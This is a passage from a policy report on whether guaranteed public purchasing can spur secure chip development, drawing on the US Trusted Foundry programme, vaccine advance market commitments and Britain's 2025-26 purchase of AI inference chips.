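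Even a large public order would not solve the weakest-link problem in adoption. An electricity company that puts CHERI controllers in its new substations may still have thousands of older devices on the same network.

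## US defence as a guaranteed customer for secure chips

Britain paid companies to develop CHERI but left them to find customers. US defence agencies have bought another kind of secure chip since 2004 through the Trusted Foundry programme, under which commercial chip plants, or foundries, make chips for weapons and intelligence systems under strict security controls. The agencies have received these chips throughout, but their orders were too small to keep either of their two suppliers at the forefront of chip technology.

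### The contract with IBM

The National Security Agency (NSA) had its own plant for sensitive chips. By the mid-2000s the plant could no longer make the most advanced ones, and the first upgrade would have cost $1.7 billion, more than the agency could afford, according to the Department of Defense's *Trusted Foundry* (2006), a budget document. The NSA and the department turned to IBM instead. McCormack's *DoD, NSA and Dependency on Foreign Microelectronics* (2016) put the initial value of IBM's contract at more than $600 million over ten years.

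The government's contract with IBM was "take or pay", which normally means that the customer pays an agreed sum even if it orders less than expected. But the contract consisted of one-year options, so the government committed to only a year at a time. The Department of Defense and the NSA each planned to pay about $42.5 million in 2007. The money covered chips, equipment maintenance and changes that IBM's plant in East Fishkill, New York, needed before it could get security clearance.

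The NSA's Trusted Access Program Office, which managed the contract, said any programme with a government sponsor could order chips. Defence programmes could use prepaid access while the money lasted, other agencies had to use their own funds, and contractors could use the plant for their own research if an agency sponsored them. Customers with small orders could share a silicon wafer. By 2015, 139 programmes used the plants, 120 of which required the security controls, according to the House Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics* (2015). Prices ranged from under $290 to more than $3,300 per chip, about what a commercial customer with an equally small order would have paid.

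To become a trusted supplier, a company needed security clearances for its buildings and staff. It also had to track who handled each chip, prevent anyone from altering the design during manufacture, and protect the design from copying. IBM could make chips from designs classified up to the Secret level.

These controls protect a chip during design, manufacture and delivery, but they do not correct weaknesses in the design. A trusted plant could faithfully produce an accelerator that exposes model weights to a compromised host. The government was also buying access to manufacturing processes that IBM already had, so the contract gave IBM little reason to research new protections.

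### Two suppliers fall behind

A second ten-year contract began in 2014, again running one year at a time. At the 2015 hearing, Representative Jackie Speier asked why the government had accepted such short commitments for chips it considered vital. Kristen Baldwin, a defence official, replied that IBM had been the only bidder and that these were the terms it was willing to negotiate.

By then IBM had left the business. In July 2015 it finished transferring its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, and paid it $1.5 billion to take them. Andre Gudger, another defence official, told the House Armed Services Committee that IBM had expected to lose $750 million a year by staying. The government spent about $65 million a year on trusted chip services from all suppliers, less than a tenth of that loss. Gudger said the government had no legal way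 to force a company to stay in a business that was losing money.

In testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak (2015) warned that the Department of Defense had no near-term alternative to IBM's former plants. By August 2014 the department had accredited 63 other suppliers, but none offered the most advanced technology it needed. The department's strategy covered tampering and leaks but not the risk of depending on one company. An advisory board had called for urgent action ten years earlier.

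Defence contractors told GAO that redesigning their systems for another supplier would take years and cost at least millions of dollars. Gudger put the department's total cost of losing access at more than $1 billion, but the department later gave a rough estimate of hundreds of millions in a written answer. In November 2015 the department asked its programmes to set aside money for lifetime purchases, which means buying all the chips of a certain type that a weapon would ever need.

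Supply continued after a US subsidiary of GlobalFoundries took over the contract under a special security agreement, and many of the same people kept making the chips in the same plants. But the technology was ageing. Chip makers name their processes in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. A navy engineer told the 2015 hearing that the state of the art was 10 nm. Two years later, Merritt (2017) reported in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* that the government's trusted plant could still make only chips of 32 nm and above.

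In August 2018 GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7 nm process, which would have kept it competitive with the most advanced manufacturers. Two months later, the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) rated the risk of the Department of Defense losing its supplier altogether as very high. GlobalFoundries had not made a profit since its founding in 2009, the defence contract brought in an estimated 2% or less of its revenue, and either side could end the contract each year.

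GlobalFoundries stayed on and in 2023 signed a third contract, worth up to $3.1 billion over ten years, according to Munoz in *US DoD signs billion-dollar semiconductor deal*. The government paid $17.3 million up front, about 0.6% of the maximum. The Trusted Access Program Office still describes the arrangement as a series of yearly options, which now run to 2033. IBM also returned as a contractor, under a ten-year contract worth up to $576 million to create a secure environment for developing advanced chips, according to Washington Technology's *IBM awarded $576M DOD chip manufacturing contract* (2024).

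With yearly options, the government risked losing its supplier, and a company that invested in special equipment risked hold-up. Vaccine buyers have tried to solve the hold-up problem by promising a price in advance. A longer contract would have reduced both risks, but IBM would probably have charged far more to stay in a business that lost $750 million a year.

### Why a guaranteed customer had little influence

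By 2016 defence accounted for just under 1% of the world's $333 billion chip market, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses report *Semiconductor Industrial Base Focus Study* (Radack, Cohen and colleagues, 2016). A Department of Defense budget document from about the same time put the share below 0.1%. The two estimates may count different purchases. For example, one may include chips inside finished equipment while the other leaves them out. The $65 million for trusted services was about 0.02% of the market.

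Small orders are also awkward to make. Radack and colleagues explain that an advanced plant typically processes 30,000 to 60,000 wafers a month and moves them in sealed containers of 25. A single container can yield about 100,000 small chips, far more than most defence programmes need. Changing products can require the plant to reset equipment, and a small customer may need as much help from the plant's engineers as a large one. The plant therefore earns more by making huge numbers of a few designs.

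The cost of designing an advanced chip is another obstacle. At the 2015 hearing, the navy engineer cited an estimate that one 10 nm design would cost more than $300 million. If a programme needed 10,000 chips, the design would add $30,000 to each, compared with $3 if a phone company sold 100 million. The engineer suggested that several defence programmes could share a design, and chip companies advised the government to combine its orders across programmes.

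*Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), a National Academies report, found that leading chip companies do not seek defence business and sometimes avoid it. They are put off by small volumes, slow procurement, export restrictions and strict security rules. The security rules also limit the government's choice of supplier. Defence officials say that 88% of microelectronics production takes place overseas, according to Army Technology. The report also concludes that the Trusted Foundry programme had limited the department's opportunities for partnerships.

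Research could make the government less dependent on a trusted plant. In split fabrication, a commercial plant makes the transistors and a secure government plant adds the wiring that connects them, so the commercial plant never sees the complete design. The Potomac Institute recommended this approach in 2015 and 2018. The Department of Defense has also funded methods for checking chips from untrusted plants. In 2017 it hoped to use several advanced plants by 2019, but in 2024 the National Academies committee was still urging it to revise rules that kept it from using commercial plants.

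This kind of research suits a government with little buying power, because it reduces the need for special treatment from a manufacturer. AI companies could use many of the same methods to check their accelerators. Chip companies told Radack and colleagues that they were interested in security research if it didn't restrict their commercial business. But they doubted that research money alone would get the defence department better access to their production lines.

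### When the government was the whole market

The US government once had far more influence over chip makers. Integrated circuits, which put many components on one piece of silicon, were new and expensive in the early 1960s. Missile and space programmes bought them because they were small, light and reliable. The economist John Tilton collected the following figures in his 1971 history of the industry, *International Diffusion of Technology*.

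| Year | US production of integrated circuits | Share bought by the US government, mainly for defence and space | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% | $2.33 |

The government's share fell because commercial sales grew even faster than its purchases, which rose from $4 million to about $115 million in six years. Radack and colleagues note that the military paid premium prices for early access, including for the Minuteman II missile. Manufacturers used this money to improve the technology. As production increased, they also learned to make chips more cheaply, which opened the market to companies that could never have paid $50 each.

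Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild, the main inventors of the integrated circuit, developed their first designs with company money rather than military research contracts. At the time, the army and air force were funding other ways to shrink electronics. The military later paid for development and production methods as well as buying chips. Nobody can say how quickly the commercial market would have grown without military support.

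This is the most encouraging example for a committed public buyer, but it depended on the government being the largest customer and on commercial customers soon wanting the same product. Neither was true of the Trusted Foundry. A phone maker has little use for a plant where staff hold security clearances, so IBM could not expect the defence contract to lead to a much larger commercial market.

An accelerator that shuts out a compromised host might meet the second condition, since AI companies and their customers have secrets to protect. The first condition is harder to meet, because AI companies buy so many accelerators that a government order may be small by comparison. A government order could still matter to the maker of a less common product, such as a device that controls traffic between secure networks.

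### The Secure Enclave award

In September 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to create production capacity for the advanced chips that the military needs (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*). If Intel succeeds, defence agencies will again have a US-owned supplier of advanced chips. The award mainly supports manufacturing capacity, and the government does not appear to have published any commitment to buy a set number of chips, so it is closer to push funding than to a promised purchase.

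In August 2025 the government agreed to take 9.9% of Intel's shares in return for money it had already awarded the company. According to Intel, the money included $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, and the company would still meet its obligations under that programme. Under separate awards for Intel's commercial plants, the Department of Commerce removed the remaining milestones and declared the projects complete because Intel had already spent enough on eligible costs. It paid Intel $7.865 billion, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). The government gained a valuable stake but gave up the right to withhold money if those plants fell behind schedule.

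The technical work has continued. A related programme, RAMP-C, paid Nvidia and other companies to make test chips with 18A, Intel's most advanced manufacturing process. It ended in July 2026 with Intel ready to make sensitive chips for defence customers, according to *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* (James, 2026). Companies that tested designs can now move to larger-scale production under Secure Enclave, according to *Intel Foundry Wraps RAMP-C, Shifts Focus to Secure Enclave* (Smith, 2026). It is unclear how many chips they will order.

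Intel also needs commercial customers, because defence orders alone are unlikely to keep an advanced plant busy. It signed its first outside customer for 18A, an unnamed company, only in November 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). Secure Enclave therefore depends on Intel's wider business succeeding, just as the Trusted Foundry depended on IBM's. As a shareholder, the government now has some influence over that business, but it also shares in the losses if too few customers come.

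### Does public demand lead companies to do more research?

Economists have studied how defence spending affects private research across many companies and industries. Most of this evidence concerns research contracts and grants, so it is less useful for predicting what would happen if a government promised to buy a finished product.

The closest evidence on purchases comes from Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*. They matched $4.2 trillion of US government contracts, from all federal agencies, to companies listed on US stock markets. Some of the contracts paid for research, and companies that did well could later receive production contracts without competing for them. Belenzon and Cioaca found that research contracts led companies to invest more of their own money in scientific research, and argue that companies did so to improve their chances of winning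 the production contracts.

An earlier version of the paper, *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, also found that this effect weakened as the government increasingly awarded research and production contracts separately. This supports the paper's explanation, although much else about corporate research changed over the same period. The promise of later sales was only implicit, so the results do not show how much more a binding promise would achieve. They also come from listed companies and may not apply to a start-up such as SCI Semiconductor.

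In Belenzon and Cioaca's theoretical model, a government that guarantees demand by offering research and production contracts together can get better results at a lower total cost if the company doing the research can also make the product. A chip company that develops a new memory protection can expect to sell the chips. A university group usually can't, so it would need a grant or a partner that expects to profit from the sales.

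Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied research funding alone in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), using data on industries in wealthy countries and on individual French firms. Governments may fund industries that were about to do more research anyway, so the study used changes in defence research budgets, which often follow wars and political decisions rather than an industry's prospects. It estimated that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to about 4% more privately funded research, and a later version estimated a somewhat larger increase.

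This is good evidence that public research money tends to add to private spending, although SEMATECH's members may have cut theirs. But Moretti and his co-authors measured total private research, which includes work that companies keep to themselves. Some of the increase may also come from companies hoping for later defence orders, as in Belenzon and Cioaca's explanation, so the measured effect of research funding may include part of the effect of expected purchases.

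How a government describes what it wants also matters. Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong studied US Air Force research competitions for small companies in *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021). The Air Force specified a narrow technology in conventional competitions, while open ones let companies propose anything they thought the Air Force might use. The first awards were small, typically about $50,000 in open competitions and $150,000 in conventional ones.

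Howell and her co-authors compared companies that narrowly won a competition with those that narrowly lost, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. Winning an open competition raised both a company's chance of attracting venture capital and its chance of later getting a defence contract outside the programme by roughly 5 to 8 percentage points. Winning a conventional competition had no clear effect on either, but it made companies more likely to win further awards from the same small-business programme, which suggests that some had come to rely on research grants.

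These competitions paid for early research by small companies, and a $50,000 award is tiny compared with the cost of developing an accelerator. The results also cover only the first few years after each award. Still, they suggest that a committed public buyer who specifies a particular design may get a product that nobody else wants. The buyer could instead specify the attacks a chip must withstand and let companies choose the design, but testers would then need a fair way to compare very different designs.

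## Vaccines bought in advance

The US government could end its contracts with defence chip makers after any year, which gives little assurance to a company that has to spend money long before its first sale. Economists have studied this problem most closely for vaccines against diseases of poor countries, and in 2009 donors committed $1.5 billion to their solution, which was to promise in advance to buy the vaccines. In 2004, the US government had set up Project BioShield, which also promised to buy medicines that did not yet exist, but its first large contract collapsed after two years.

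### The hold-up problem

Suppose a company could develop a malaria vaccine for $500 million and then make it for $1 a dose. Donors would be willing to promise $5 a dose to get it. But once the vaccine exists, the company has already spent the $500 million, so it would accept $1.10 a dose rather than sell nothing. Donors want to vaccinate as many children as they can afford, so they will offer little more than $1. The company foresees this and never develops the vaccine, even though both sides would have preferred a deal at $5.

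Economists call this the hold-up problem. Rachel Glennerster, an economist who has worked on it for many years, described it to 80,000 Hours as time inconsistency. Buyers would be willing to pay in advance, but once the product exists they face a lot of pressure to keep the price down, especially if poor people need it. A patent keeps competitors away but gives little protection against a buyer with this much bargaining power.

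In their 2004 book *Strong Medicine*, Glennerster and Michael Kremer proposed an advance market commitment. Donors publish a specification for a vaccine and set aside a fixed sum. An independent committee decides whether a vaccine meets the specification, so donors can't reject a good one to save money. Each time a poor country buys a dose, donors top up the price to a guaranteed level until the fund is spent. In return, the company must then keep selling the vaccine at close to production cost. A $2 billion fund could add $4 to the price of 500 million doses, and donors would pay nothing if no vaccine met the specification.

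When Nath (2005) reviewed *Strong Medicine*, only about 10% of the $70 billion the world spent each year on pharmaceutical research went to diseases affecting 90% of its population. She thought the book's plan to commit in advance to buying vaccines would waste less money than ordinary aid because it pays only for results. But she pointed out that nobody had explained why politicians would want to fund it.

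### Paying for research and paying for factories

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, showed that the best design depends on how close the vaccine is to completion. The promise to buy has to get a company to do the research if nobody has invented the vaccine yet, or to build enough factories for poor countries if it is nearly finished. A fund that gets the research done may still fail completely to get enough factories built.

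Suppose one company has a finished vaccine. Each dose costs $1 to make, plus $2 for the factory. The first doses are worth $6 each to the donor, and the value of an additional dose falls by $1 with every additional 50 million doses made per year. It makes sense to add capacity until the next dose is worth only its full cost of $3, which happens at 150 million doses a year.

But the company has to build the factory before it bargains with the donor. If they split the gains equally, the company gets half of a dose's value minus the $1 production cost. That half covers the factory cost of $2 per dose only if the dose is worth at least $5, so the company builds capacity for just 50 million doses.

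Now suppose the donor sets aside $2 billion, which earns 5% interest until someone spends it. In the model of Kremer and colleagues, the result depends on how the fund pays out:

| How the $2 billion fund pays out | Doses the company can make per year |
|---|---|
| No fund | 50 million |
| A fixed top-up per dose until the money runs out | 50 million |
| A share of the fund in proportion to promised supply, up to 100 million doses a year | 100 million |
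| Everything for supplying 150 million doses a year, otherwise nothing | 150 million |

With a fixed top-up, the company eventually collects the whole fund no matter how little capacity it builds. A bigger factory would empty the fund sooner, but the company gains nothing from that because the remaining money earns interest. When the payment depends on the promised supply, the company earns more by building more capacity. Kremer and colleagues found that linking payment to supply keeps this advantage when several companies compete.

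Even the fixed top-up encourages research on a vaccine that nobody has invented. Without the fund, the company in the example would earn profits worth $250 million from its 50 million doses a year, so it would spend at most $250 million on research. The $2 billion fund raises that limit to $1.25 billion. The company gains only half of the fund because the donor bargains the other half back through a lower price.

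For a distant vaccine, donors also have to describe a product they have never seen. A company might meet every written requirement with a vaccine that hardly anyone wants. The donor can't credibly threaten to refuse it, because the money is locked in the fund and the donor and the company could both gain by agreeing to release it. Kremer and colleagues therefore want the countries that use the vaccine to pay a small part of the price. A country has no reason to pay even 20 cents for a useless vaccine, so its refusal acts as what they call a "kill switch".

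Donors are also more likely to overpay for a nearly finished vaccine. Years before production, neither side knows what a dose will cost to make. By the time the vaccine is nearly finished, the company has a good idea and the donor doesn't, so the donor may have to offer enough to cover high production costs and then discover that the company's costs were low. Critics can then attack the payment as a giveaway, as they did with the first advance market commitment.

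### $1.5 billion for a pneumonia vaccine

In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes severe pneumonia, killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. That year Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine. Gavi, an alliance that helps poor countries buy vaccines, ran the programme from 2009. The World Bank handled the donors' money, UNICEF signed the contracts, and an independent committee judged whether each vaccine met the specification.

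The economists who advised on the design, including Kremer, Levin and Snyder, recommended tying each company's share of the fund to the supply it promised. A company that promised 30 million of the 200 million doses needed each year would get 15% of the fund, or $225 million. GSK and Pfizer each signed a ten-year contract on these terms in March 2010.

The contracts capped the normal price at $3.50 a dose. The fund added $3.50 a dose for about the first fifth of the doses, so companies received $7.00 for each of those. If the normal price had never fallen, the average price over the 300 million doses in each contract would have been $4.25.

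The fund paid only for the top-up. Gavi sent UNICEF $448 million for the vaccine in 2019, of which just $74 million came from the fund, according to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report*. Manufacturers therefore relied heavily on Gavi's general aid budget, although Gavi had guaranteed few purchases. Its standard guarantee covered 20%, 15% and 10% of the promised annual supply in a contract's first three years. For a ten-year contract of 30 million doses a year, Gavi guaranteed 13.5 million of the 300 million doses.

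In 2013 Pfizer agreed to cut its normal price to $3.40 and then to $3.30 in return for a stronger guarantee from Gavi, which promised to pay for 80% of the doses contracted for 2013 to 2015.

| Year | Doses bought that year (million) | Countries using an eligible vaccine | Share of children covered | Children vaccinated since the start (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7 | 1 | 1% | 0.4 |
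| 2012 | 58 | 24 | 9% | 10 |
| 2014 | 100 | 46 | 28% | 46 |
| 2016 | 164 | 57 | 43% | 110 |
| 2018 | 149 | 59 | 48% | 184 |

By the end of 2019 the total had reached an estimated 225 million children in 60 countries. Coverage stayed below half mainly because India, by far the largest eligible country, started only in 2017 and in only a few states. The rollout also had early delays. Gavi expected demand to exceed supply in 2013, so both manufacturers produced as much as they could in 2012, but some shortages remained.

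UNICEF left part of the fund unspent to attract new manufacturers. In June 2020 the Serum Institute of India became the third supplier, charging $2.00 a dose, 43% less than the original price (Gavi, 2020). Holding money back can increase competition, but it also reduces the reward for whoever finishes first. The smaller reward hardly mattered here because two companies' vaccines were almost ready, but it could matter a great deal for a product that nobody has invented.

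### What the fund can take credit for

Pfizer's and GSK's vaccines were about to reach the market when the programme began, according to The Pharma Letter's *Gavi pneumonia vaccine pledge wins qualified support from MSF* (2020), so the fund can't have prompted their invention. The Center for Global Development, a think tank whose working group had developed the plan, argued that a promise to buy such vaccines would still encourage companies to adapt them for worldwide use and make large numbers of doses for poor countries.

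Politics probably influenced the choice too. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, point out that companies with a nearly finished product have more reason to lobby, while politicians want a success before they leave office. Kremer and colleagues suspect that a vaccine further from completion would have brought larger benefits.

One estimate of how much the fund sped up the rollout comes from comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi paid for both over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an advance market commitment. Its coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer children would have received it, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

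This is the best available evidence that the commitment worked, but it rests on a single comparison. The two vaccines differed in more than their funding. For example, they had different manufacturers, and governments wanted them to different degrees. Kremer and colleagues also helped design the programme they evaluated, and they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. A review in *Unjournal Evals* called for further checks on their estimates.

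The Serum Institute's vaccine is a better test of whether the fund encouraged research. Development started in 2008, a year after donors made their pledge, and the vaccine passed WHO's quality review in December 2019. But the Gates Foundation also paid for part of the development, so the fund was at most one of the reasons the vaccine was developed. Gavi's review of the lessons also found that an advance market commitment needs other forces alongside it.

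The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2020) thought the price was too high. It argued that the designers knew too little about manufacturing costs and that a ceiling below $3.50 might still have attracted both companies. It also warned that countries might not be able to afford the vaccine once they lost Gavi's support.

Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little is much worse than offering too much, because children die if companies refuse. They calculated how large the risk of refusal would have to be to make $3.50 a better offer than $2.00. If donors' next best use of the money cost $1,638 for each year of healthy life saved, a 1.5% risk would be enough. If it cost $150, the risk would have to exceed 25%.

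Donors could probably have paid less, as the critics argued. Both companies kept supplying after prices fell to about $3, and Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one of them would probably have taken a lower offer. But donors learned this only afterwards. Even $3.50 was far below the $12 or more that lower-income countries in the Americas paid.

### Project BioShield

Congress created Project BioShield in July 2004, less than three years after letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The program had $5.6 billion to spend over ten years on vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. The Department of Health and Human Services could sign a contract for a product if it expected the product to qualify for approval within eight years. The department generally paid nothing until the company delivered a substantial part of the order. The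 law allowed an advance of up to 10%, but a company that failed to deliver had to pay it back.

The large pharmaceutical companies mostly stayed away. They could afford to wait for payment, but their scientists could instead work on ordinary medicines that might earn more than $1 billion a year from millions of patients. BioShield had an average of $560 million a year for all threats. If the government changed its mind about buying an anthrax vaccine, the company that made it would have few other customers. Until late 2005, the company also had no special legal protection if the vaccine harmed people.

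That left smaller companies, for which waiting for payment is expensive. Suppose a company spends $50 million a year for six years on a product that has a 50% chance of working, and its investors expect a return of 20% a year. Including that return, the project will have cost $496 million by the end. Because it has only a 50% chance of success, the company needs a promise of $993 million to break even on average. If the government paid half of the costs as the work progressed, a final payment of $496 million would be enough.

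Paying only for success would cost the government an expected $496 million. Sharing the costs would reduce this to about $418 million, including 5% interest on the early payments, because the government can borrow more cheaply than a small company. But if the product failed, the government would lose the $150 million it had already paid.

In November 2004 the department gave its first large BioShield contract to VaxGen, a small Californian company whose HIV vaccine had failed in trials the year before. VaxGen was to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million and deliver the first 25 million within two years. It had government research grants for the vaccine, but under the purchase contract the department would pay only on delivery.

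The vaccine turned out to be unstable in storage. In November 2006 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, stopped VaxGen from starting its next trial. The company missed the deadline for the trial, and the department cancelled the contract in December.

GAO investigated the failure in 2007 and concluded that the department had awarded the contract too early in the vaccine's development and that VaxGen had taken unrealistic risks. VaxGen had accepted a very tight schedule even though it lacked technical expertise and had few ways to raise more money. The two sides also signed before anyone knew what data the government would need to use the vaccine in an emergency. The FDA did not publish its guidance on this until 2005.

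A promise to pay on delivery is supposed to screen out companies that don't expect to succeed. But a company that is running out of money has little to lose, so it may accept terms that a stronger one would refuse. Taxpayers avoided paying $877.5 million for a vaccine that didn't work, but the government lost two years and still had no new vaccine.

Congress changed the rules the same month the contract ended. The department could now pay up to half of a contract's value for milestones, such as completing a trial, and companies could keep the money even if the product later failed. Congress also created an agency, BARDA, to fund the stage between basic research and a purchase contract.

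In 2007 the Danish company Bavarian Nordic received a contract worth about $500 million for 20 million doses of a safer smallpox vaccine, with some of the money due before delivery. The company delivered the doses, and the FDA approved the vaccine in 2019. The result is encouraging, though the US government had also supported the vaccine's earlier development. Milestone payments bring back some of the risks of push funding, because a company can complete a trial on time and still have a poor vaccine.

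### What makes a promise believable

Developers have to know that the buyer can't spend the money on something else. In Kremer and colleagues' model, a fixed top-up has no effect on investment if the donor can still redirect the fund. The donor would then count every dollar it paid the developer as a dollar lost to other projects, and would bargain just as hard as before. Placing the money with a third party helps, as does a contract the developer can enforce in court.

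Neither programme fully protected companies that were still doing research. Congress had set aside BioShield's money ten years ahead but later moved more than $1 billion to other uses, including earlier-stage research. Usher (2020) reports in *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* that donors to the pneumococcal fund withdrew all the remaining money two days after the Serum Institute signed its contract and gave it to a new fund for COVID-19 vaccines. The programme was due to end that year anyway, but other manufacturers expected WHO's approval in 2021 or 2022, too late to receive any of the money.

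The promise also has to last as long as the research and be large enough to compete with a company's other opportunities. But a very generous offer can be hard to believe, because the buyer will have a strong reason to back out later. Paying part of the money at milestones reduces this problem, since the company has less at stake by the time it delivers.

An advance commitment works only if the buyer can specify what it is promising to buy. A loose specification allows poor products to qualify, but if the buyer keeps the right to reject anything that disappoints it, developers face hold-up again. The pneumococcal specification was fairly easy to write because a vaccine already existed for the strains common in rich countries. Donors could list the additional strains they wanted covered and test whether a new vaccine covered them.

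The US government's 2020 contract with Pfizer for a COVID-19 vaccine was simpler still. The government agreed to pay about $2 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised the vaccine. The FDA already had experts and procedures for judging vaccines, so the buyer didn't have to invent a test. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) examines the pneumococcal fund and the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines. It concludes that the approach is promising but needs other measures alongside it.

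A precise specification can also exclude better ideas. Nath objected that a fund for vaccines gives companies no reason to look for a cheaper way to fight the same disease. Kremer and colleagues give the example of a malaria vaccine that becomes useless because scientists have wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. Nath suggested paying for any treatment according to how much illness it prevents. This gives developers more freedom but makes their income harder to predict, and someone has to measure the benefit.

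Small payments from users can reveal some failures that the specification missed, but only if users can judge the product. A health ministry can see whether children still get pneumonia, but buyers of secure chips usually can't tell how well the protection works, so their willingness to pay is much weaker evidence that the product works. For such products, a government would first have to pay researchers to develop a reliable test, because without one it couldn't specify what it was promising to buy.

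## Britain's advance purchase of AI chips, and how a public buyer of AI security would work

Donors could promise to buy pneumonia vaccines because they had a way to test them. Few such tests exist for AI security. In November 2025 the British government promised to buy AI chips that did not yet exist, but it asked for speed, which is easier to test than security. It plans to spend another £250 million on a second round and could still ask for security in that round.

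### A promise to buy inference chips

In *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*, the government offered to spend up to £100 million as the "first customer" of British start-ups that build AI hardware. *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* reports that Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, modelled the offer on Britain's purchases of COVID-19 vaccines. The chips are for inference (running a finished model rather than training one) and will go into the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers that researchers, small companies and public bodies can use for free.

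In *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, the minister Narayan (2025) wrote that the government would buy AI chips once companies reached a performance benchmark, subject to due diligence. The letter gave the maximum budget but not the benchmark, the price or the delivery date.

In June 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) raised the sum to £150 million in its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). The money is part of a £750 million budget for a new AIRR supercomputer. Another £250 million will buy more specialised chips later, and the remaining £350 million will pay for hardware from established suppliers and for the data centre, according to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to organisations that might host the machine. The new chips must outperform the current state of the art, according to the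 UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. The government does not appear to have published how large the improvement must be or how it will measure it.

DSIT planned to award the contracts in the summer. Three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, received them on 6 December, for a total of £146.8 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Lumai, which grew out of research at Oxford, uses light instead of electrons for part of the computing. The department does not appear to have published each company's share, the number of chips, or what happens if a chip misses the benchmark.

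*UK Chip Plans*, from the US think tank CEPA, singles out the purchase as an interesting step beyond grants. The purchase differs from the vaccine commitment, whose fund stayed open for a decade, so the Serum Institute of India could join long after GSK and Pfizer. The British government has already allocated 98% of its £150 million, and a fourth chip company will have to wait for the second round. The British purchase is more like the US government's advance order of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine.

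The chips were also probably well advanced before the award. DSIT wants the first ones running by early 2028, little more than a year after the award, while an AI chip has typically taken three to four years to design. As with the pneumonia vaccines, the promise to buy can help companies finish and manufacture a product, but it can hardly have caused them to invent one.

The government's Sovereign AI fund has also invested in two of the suppliers, buying shares in OLIX in a funding round announced in August and in Fractile in November. Officials who decide whether these companies' chips have met the benchmark will therefore know that a rejection would hurt the government's investment. The vaccine donors left this decision to an independent committee, but the British government does not appear to have appointed one.

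### Why security got £18 million

DSIT's plan also includes an £18 million Hardware Security R&D Programme. It will support joint work by government, industry and universities on problems such as memory security, and help turn research into commercial products. It includes a Secure Hardware Lab, according to EconoTimes' *Britain Says AI Hardware Support Topped £300 Million Since June* (2026). This push funding makes up less than 2% of the plan's £1.1 billion and is an eighth of the value of the contracts for fast chips.

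DSIT did not say why it kept security out of the purchase, but the plan's purpose partly explains it. According to City AM's *Liz Kendall hails ‘Brit-maxxing’ as Labour bets £1.1bn on AI chip race*, Kendall wanted British companies to win 5% of the world market for AI chips and justified the plan by pointing out that five companies control 70% of global AI computing power. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* makes a similar argument about dependence on foreign suppliers, after a decision abroad suddenly cut British firms off from a leading AI model. A government with these aims wants chips that customers around the world will buy, and customers mostly choose chips for their speed and running costs.

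Speed is also much easier to measure than security. A tester can run the same model on two chips and compare how many words each produces per second and how much electricity each uses. No equally simple test compares how well the chips protect the model. In January 2026 the government was still asking companies which security problems needed research.

AIRR may not need very secure chips either. DSIT asks potential hosts for two common security certificates, ISO 27001 and Cyber Essentials Plus, or a credible plan to obtain them by December 2028. The first chips could therefore run for most of a year before the site has either certificate. Hosts may also have to meet stricter rules, such as on access control and monitoring. These requirements are sensible for a research computer, but they concern daily operations and fall far short of SL5, the security level meant to stop attacks by the most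 capable states.

The missing test is the hardest of these problems to fix, because companies can't aim for a security benchmark until someone has developed it, whereas a minister can quickly change the goals of the next purchase. DSIT says that public buyers should set expectations for security as well as performance, and that it will adapt the supercomputer's requirements as technology changes. The £250 million round could therefore include a security requirement if a test is ready in time.

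### Agencies that could buy security

Several British public bodies already buy new technology from small companies, but none has promised to buy better protection for AI models.

| British scheme | Money | What suppliers can count on |
|---|---|---|
| Advance purchase of inference chips | £150 million | Three companies have contracts, for chips chosen on performance |
| Second AIRR chip purchase | £250 million | A planned purchase with no published security requirement |
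| Sovereign AI procurement scheme | £180 million | Contracts to develop solutions to problems the government sets |
| Hardware Security R&D Programme | £18 million | Support for research, with no promised purchase |
| HMGCC Co-Creation | Varies by project | A first contract, with no promise of a second |

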